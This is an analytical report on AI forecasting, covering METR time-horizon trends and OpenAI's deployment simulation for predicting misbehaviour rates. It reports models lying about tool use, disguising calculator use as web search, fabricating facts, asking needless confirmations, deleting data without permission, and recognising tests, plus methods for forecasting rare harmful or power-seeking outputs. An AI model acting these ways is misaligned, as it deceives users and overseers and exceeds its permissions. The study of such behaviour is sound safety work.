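### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new predictions on 14 January 2026. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

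Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The new measurement was a weak basis for such a large revision. Its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the hardest tasks, leaving METR few that could show its limits. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

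In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned and far below the one that replaced it. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new, harder tasks by then, but it is a good reason not to treat an early rescoring as final.

Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, two in each of five categories. She gave the easier task in each pair about an 80 percent chance of being done by the end of the year, and the harder one about 20 percent. By 13 August, AI systems had clearly done two of the ten, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably made a simple visual novel. They had also proved new theorems, but it was unclear whether they could write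 the papers. Nobody had reported an AI planning a wedding.

Reviewing this list on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. This judgment rests more on how far ahead of schedule mathematics was than on the number of tasks completed, which was roughly on schedule. With five tasks given an 80 percent chance and five a 20 percent chance, the expected total by December was five, and AI had completed two to four by mid-August. Cotra also points out that the tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than ordinary work.

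The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains many dated predictions on the way to AI taking over AI research. Early in 2026 the group graded 15 numerical predictions by pace, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The average was 0.75 and the median 0.84. But seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the group considered less central, so it preferred to average by category, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. The preference is reasonable, but forecasters who don't fix the weights in advance can choose among several grades once they know the results.

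One prediction was a SWE-Bench Verified score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was about 75, as Aaron Staley noted in a comment on *tdko's Shortform*, a thread by tdo (2025). Another commenter there thought that GPT-5 was strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve. The curve's predicted horizon at 80 percent success was four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026 (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026), only a few months later than predicted.

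In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) estimated that AI progress up to October 2026 had run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Revenue had grown faster than the scenario projected. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most, including Todd's own, had underestimated the pace of progress. As a member of a forecasting panel in the second half of 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23 percent, but models had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events,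 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

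"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. The AI Digest's respondents correctly expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd expected 32 percent by the end of 2026. Scoring before the deadline also makes forecasts look slower than they are, because a forecast that is too slow can fail early, but one that is too fast can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this bias to explain.

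*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters have overestimated AI where it matters most. Using data on AI use inside two developers, it estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled people take, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. This evidence concerns work inside companies rather than benchmarks, so it doesn't contradict Todd's finding that benchmark scores rose faster than most people predicted.

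### How METR's trend has moved

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published two doubling times, 212 days for models since 2019 and 104 days for models from 2024 alone, which give very different forecasts for later models. The table starts both forecasts from the 59 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time.

| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
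| Doubling every 212 days | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Doubling every 104 days | 6.1 hours | 9.9 hours |
| METR's measurement | 4.8 or 5.3 hours | about 12 hours |

The long-run trend was too low by a factor of two for Opus 4.5 and by a factor of four for Opus 4.6. The faster trend was within a factor of about 1.3 for both. Choosing the faster trend as the "real" forecast now would be hindsight, because in March 2025 it was based on a handful of models and the researchers gave the slower trend as their main forecast.

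Opus 4.5 has two measurements because METR changed its tasks between them. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, removed or corrected some of the old ones, and retested 14 models (METR, 2026). The doubling times, in days, changed as follows:

| Estimate | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 212 | 191 | 104 |
| January 2026, old tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
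| January 2026, new tasks | 196 | 131 | 89 |

The last two rows cover the same periods, though not exactly the same models, so most of the difference between them comes from the measurements. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line steeper. The figure since 2019 did not change, but METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of testing them again.

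In twelve months, a five-hour horizon would grow to 18 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 34 hours with 131 days, and 86 hours with 89 days. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours falls between the first two results.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months for time horizons. At that rate, the time horizon of public models should have risen from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 50 hours in a year. METR measured at most 27 hours on its new tasks. The most likely reason for the gap is that the old and new tasks have slightly different scales, so a forecast in hours can look right or wrong depending on which tasks METR uses to score it.

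Growth rates are safer to forecast than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short by a typical difference between people. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, but the analysis could not test for this.

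*METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the January revision, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributed the speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Developers had started with little of this training and could increase it very quickly, but not for long, because it would soon take up a large share of their computing power. The essay therefore predicted that the doubling time would return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. It was still 3.6 months in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not begun, but the forecast covers 2027 as well.

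### Changes in training that no replay contained

Pimpale and colleagues warned in their paper that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Nearly all the models they used had improved through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, gave developers a second way to raise scores, and the earlier trend contained almost no information about how much it would raise them.

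Perplexity figures that OpenAI released in late 2026 give an idea of the size of the change. Perplexity rises and falls with the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that the lack of improvement in perplexity is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text. If the figures are even roughly right, a perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's pretraining loss would have predicted hardly any progress.

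A replay of results from before September 2024 could not have exposed this weakness, because every held-out model would have had the same kind of training as the models used to fit the forecast.

Todd's account of the misses fits this. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress then continued at the faster rate. Todd also admits misreading the S-curve of benchmark scores. Near the bottom of the curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so low scores on a hard benchmark can hide rapid progress.

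Reasoning models do not explain every miss. The trend forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, and the survey respondents' forecasts for Cybench were less accurate than the trend line, even though many respondents knew about o3. Some respondents did not extrapolate the Cybench scores, and others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Forecasters who know about a new training method may also misjudge how much to adjust for it, as the overshoot on FrontierMath after the o3 announcement shows.

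A second change may now be under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the difference. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

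Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who forecast only public models could therefore correctly predict a steady pace but miss an acceleration inside the company.

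### Few outcomes and moving targets

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents but only five benchmark results to score them against. Adding respondents makes the median forecast more stable, but it doesn't add results to test that forecast. The five results are also not independent, because a handful of new models set all the records and a model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at the others.

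If the errors on n benchmarks all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average carries as much information as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks count as 5/3 independent ones, or fewer than two. The true correlation is unknown, and the survey's errors were not all in the same direction, but treating the five results as five separate successes would be a mistake.

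These results are too few to settle the larger disagreements behind the forecasts. Respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasting scores did not differ significantly. Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks measure little of what matters, and a year of benchmark scores does not test that opinion.

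Forecasters mostly predict things that are easy to score. In the AI Digest survey, the benchmark questions had the best data and got the best answers. A forecaster's average score would look worse if someone else had chosen the questions, for instance by drawing them at random from the decisions a regulator has to make.

Targets also change after the forecast, so somebody has to preserve the tasks and the marking as well as record the prediction. In July 2025 the maintainers of OSWorld revised most of its tasks, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded the final score as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the survey's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. On FrontierMath, the starting figure of about 24 percent came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but Epoch AI measured the result, and in its tests o3 scored at most about 19 percent.

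Forecasts recorded in advance are slow to test because researchers have to wait for the results. Pimpale and colleagues could run three rounds of replay as soon as they had the data, but a single round of real forecasting took eleven months. Repeating it twenty times would take almost two decades. Forecasting only a month or two ahead would produce results faster, but it would mostly show how well the method works over that short a period.

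### Whether a wide interval excuses a miss

A defender of the trend method could reply that one bad year does not refute a forecast with realistic error bars. Pimpale and colleagues expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 in late 2025, a year ahead of the central date but inside the interval. That score omits two tasks, and the model may not have reached 1 on the full benchmark, since that would require an average of at least 0.68 on those two.

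The reply is correct but incomplete. The interval runs from 6 to 99 months after the forecast, with the central date at 22 months. A log-normal distribution fits these three numbers fairly well and gives a roughly 13 percent chance of passing 1 by the end of 2025, and events with that probability are common.

But an interval of almost eight years is very hard to contradict. To contradict it, scores would have had to reach 1 within six months or stay below 1 until the middle of 2033. A correct forecast this wide is weak evidence that the method works, and the range is almost useless to a developer deciding when to have safeguards ready.

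The log score is a fairer test than whether the result fell inside the interval. If the score did pass 1, the trend method's forecast of 13 percent gets a log score of 2.0. Someone who gave it an even chance would get 0.69, and the survey median of 1.1 suggests that at least half the respondents thought it more likely than not. The trend method therefore did clearly worse on this question than an informed guess, but this one miss doesn't refute it. Several such misses on unrelated questions, all in the same direction, would be much stronger evidence against it.

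The interval also made no allowance for a new way of training. It was wide because the data were few. Pimpale and colleagues calculated it by refitting their curves to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and for RE-Bench they had scores from only eight models. Resampling reproduces only the variation among existing models, so with ten times as many models of the older kind, the interval would have been much narrower.

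## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour after release

Benchmark forecasters often wait months for a handful of results. Forecasters of model misbehaviour can check their predicted rates within weeks, because a popular assistant writes millions of responses soon after its release. Making the forecast is harder, because developers mostly test new models on invented or deliberately difficult prompts, and failure rates on those prompts poorly predict failure rates among ordinary users. In deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams and colleagues instead replayed the openings of real ChatGPT conversations.

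### From old conversations to a predicted rate

The forecast for GPT-5.4 started from conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and took five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
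3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add any that turn up.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have an AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, apply them to the new responses. The share it flags is the predicted rate.
5. After the release, use the same grader and instructions on real GPT-5.4 conversations, and compare the two rates.

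Because the same grader marks both sets, the forecast can be accurate even if the grader is not. If the grader misses half of all cases both before and after the release, the two rates can still match, although each is half the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour are disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results.

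The new model writes only one response per conversation, so the method cannot show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Results for three releases

GPT-5 was the first model in the series, so the main accuracy figures cover the three that followed. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are historical replays. The main forecast for GPT-5.4 is the outcome-blinded one from April, which includes improvements the researchers made to the simulation after the release.

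OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models). The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence, which repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

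Persistence can't predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common, so the researchers compared the simulation's predictions of this with those from OpenAI's usual difficult-prompt tests. These tests use real prompts that made earlier models fail. If a new model fails on more of the prompts than the old one did, the tests predict a rise. The tests cover nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of disallowed content.

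In these nine categories, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes this large.

Only four of the 13 cases come from the outcome-blinded forecast. The simulation was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content. None of the models failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. When smaller changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 cases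 out of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the gap between 92 and 54 percent overstates its advantage.

### The preregistered tests

Before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered two hypotheses, that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than persistence and that it would do so more accurately than the difficult prompts. They converted the difficult-prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models.

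To test whether the simulation scored better than the other method, they took the difference between the two methods' log scores in each category. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore recalculated the average difference for every combination of signs, about a million for 20 categories. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours the simulation at least as strongly as in the real data.

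| Forecasts | Simulation against persistence | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcome-blinded | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the results were known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The simulation never had a significant advantage over persistence. It did better than the difficult prompts in April, but the prospective forecasts from March did not show a significant advantage over those prompts either.

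The last row corrects the difficult-prompt rates and a copying error that listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the copying error made persistence look much worse than it was, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues reported this correction although it weakened the case for their own method. They caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they corrected that baseline after seeing the results.

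### Why persistence is hard to beat

The table gives some of GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 responses. Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (persistence) | Simulation | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
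| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A persistence forecast assumes the rate will not change, so its error equals the size of the change. Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4, so persistence was off by a factor of 1.13. The simulation would have needed a smaller error to be more accurate, and its typical error is a factor of 1.5. It starts from an imperfect copy of the product, whereas persistence starts from a rate measured in the product. The simulation was closer than persistence in three of the nine categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the 11 that changed by more.

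Those eight wins are less useful than they look, because before a release a developer knows which changes the simulation predicts but not which rates will actually change that much. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a change of at least a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rate in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and the simulation beat persistence in four.

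The most serious error was on calculator hacking, where the forecast would have led a developer who trusted it to think the problem was almost solved. The simulated rate was a sixth of GPT-5.2's real rate, but the behaviour actually became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Fabricated facts did even more damage in the formal test, although the forecast was only 2.5 times too low. For a small real rate q and a forecast p, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

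q·ln(q/p) − q + p

When forecasts are off by the same ratio, the penalty is proportional to the real rate, so common behaviours affect the average most. The penalty for the miss on fabricated facts was about 1.4 times the penalty for the miss on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the average over the other 19 categories would have favoured the simulation. The grader is also less precise for fabricated facts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The failed test is therefore weak evidence that persistence is the better method, but the claim that the simulation is better remains unsupported.

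A developer could also combine the two methods by applying the simulated relative change to the previous model's real rate. The simulated harassment rate fell 3 percent, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer than the simulated rate to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. Over the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, the typical (geometric mean) error falls from 1.48 to 1.39. The gain is small, and the calculation uses results that are already known, so the combined method needs a test on a later model.

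### Imperfect copies and changed conversations

The simulation can go wrong because it differs from the real product or because people start different conversations with the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 responded to openings from its own users' conversations. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate, then

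F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

S/R measures the mismatch between the simulation and the product, because S and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversations. F/S measures the effect of changed conversations, because F and S come from the same model in the same simulation. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, if the mismatch halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 25 percent too low.

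For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the mismatch. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21. With a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the mismatch must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they used different software from the kind that serves real users, which they have since fixed.

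This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can repair software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. A developer can also measure the mismatch before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. But this test of changed conversations covers only two models from the same series, released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a step change in what models can do. If a new model could manage a user's bank account, for example, hardly any old conversations would include a request to do that.

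Rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between successive releases. Some of this drift may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new standing instructions for the model. The researchers drew conversation openings from a long period, and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

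### New misbehaviour and models that recognise tests

The automatic search in step 3 is meant to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, which a list of 20 categories cannot cover. Calculator hacking was the only new kind known to have appeared in ChatGPT during the period. It started with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it before that model's release. This is one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

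For GPT-5.4, the researchers had registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 responses. A behaviour at exactly that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5 percent. The search of real conversations found nothing new. This supports the prediction only if the search reliably finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers assumed.

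Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test might behave better or worse because of it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

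### Older public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use ChatGPT's private conversations. To find out what these researchers could do with public data, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which the grader used to judge misaligned actions. When the grader didn't have that reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference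 that was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

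Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the responses. For the 11 models they could compare, the resulting ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches behaviour in real use. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

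### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. The new model's actions will differ from the old model's, so the recorded results will no longer match them. Researchers cannot safely let the new model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

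Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the result of each action. They gave this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents.

Another model judged realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picking the one it thought was real. With little help, the simulator fooled this judge 11.6 percent of the time. With all the extra information, it fooled the judge 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This result is more relevant to forecasting, because a simulated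 continuation can look real and still make misbehaviour more or less likely.

The simulations may not stay this realistic. For the later model GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated version won only 42 percent of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol itself was the judge. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that a task is artificial, and that newer models are better at noticing them. OpenAI therefore needs to keep checking the forecasts against real use.

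### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 56 of every 100,000 responses would break the company's rules on harassment. It described the method as experimental and its biases as sometimes significant.

Two months later, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. The new card predicted a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5, so most of the gap between 56 and 8.6 probably comes from changes in measurement. OpenAI had published the GPT-5.5 forecasts before the results were known, and could have tested them by keeping the old simulation running alongside the new one until it had scored them.

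The GPT-5.6 forecasts were designed more carefully. OpenAI simulated both models on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and reported mainly the relative changes, including a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content. It also compared simulated GPT-5.5 behaviour with that of the real product. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI called changes significant at p-values below 0.1, without adjusting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, such a rule could flag up to two by chance on average.

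OpenAI has partly checked one forecast for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees, but it did not publish the figures behind this comparison. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made this an easier test than forecasting from the old model's sessions alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

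### Behaviours too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a popular assistant might produce it every day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts such failures from queries that have not yet caused one. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. Researchers can estimate p by repeating the query many times or, if only one exact answer counts, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word fragment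 in that answer.

Among more queries, the highest p will usually be higher. To predict how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = b − a·ψ

The highest score among n queries is roughly the score that a share 1/n of all queries exceeds. Substituting 1/n for the share gives ψ = (ln n + b)/a, so −ln p falls as a power of n. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test.

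Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent each have a probability p of at least 0.0001 of producing the harmful answer, and the top 0.1 percent have a p of at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so −ln p falls by a quarter from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 5.2 for the worst in 10,000 and 3.9 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would have a p of about 0.02 and produce the harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

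The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Just as averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, the maxima of large samples often tend towards one of three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect a Gumbel tail here, but they assume it and then check how well the forecasts work.

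The main test used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract harmful information. The line, fitted to between 100 and 1,000 queries, predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When 900 queries were used to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

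A factor of ten is a large error, but the forecast can still be more useful than assuming that a behaviour absent from the test will never occur. The risk also adds up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent.

The researchers also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer would most need a forecast when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the simpler one.

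In all these tests, the held-out queries came from the same source as the fitted ones and differed only in number. The method assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, but people who want harmful answers will change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. With a fit to only ten points, a few unusual queries can change the slope considerably. In the example, if −ln p fell by 20 or 30 percent with each tenfold increase in queries instead of 25, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.012 or 0.034.

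Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may mostly reflect how much the prompts in a dataset differ in harmfulness. If so, a developer who wrote the test queries differently could get a different line for the same model.

Pernice and Aranguri address the related problem of estimating how often a model will do something rare in a given situation. An established approach, importance sampling, draws responses from a distribution in which the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the difference. If a response is 100 times as likely in that distribution as in the real model, it counts as a hundredth of a case. Pernice and Aranguri cite a study in which this reduced the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20. Their own method also uses a version of the model with less safety training. On Qwen 3 4B, a small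 public model, it needed a thirtieth as many responses as ordinary sampling. With either method, a developer still has to know which situations will arise in use.

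## Tests of whether accuracy carries over to new tasks and settings

A firm deciding whether to use a model wants to know how often the model will do the firm's own work properly, but it can usually find forecasts only for benchmarks. The straight line through the invented benchmark's four scores predicts 66 for year five. Suppose a firm takes that figure as a guide to its own results. If the best model then scores 68 on the benchmark but succeeds on 45 percent of the firm's tasks, the forecast was within 2 points of the benchmark score but 21 points too high for the firm.

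### Splitting the error in two

Let F be the forecast, B the benchmark score in year five and W the success rate at the firm in the same year. Then

F − W = (F − B) + (B − W)
21 = −2 + 23

F − B is the forecast error on the benchmark. B − W is the setting gap, the difference between the two settings at the later date. The equation holds for any numbers because B cancels out. Separating the two parts is useful because different evidence is relevant to each. A year-five test on the same benchmark measures only the forecast error of −2, even if the forecast was made before the results, because the test includes none of the firm's tasks.

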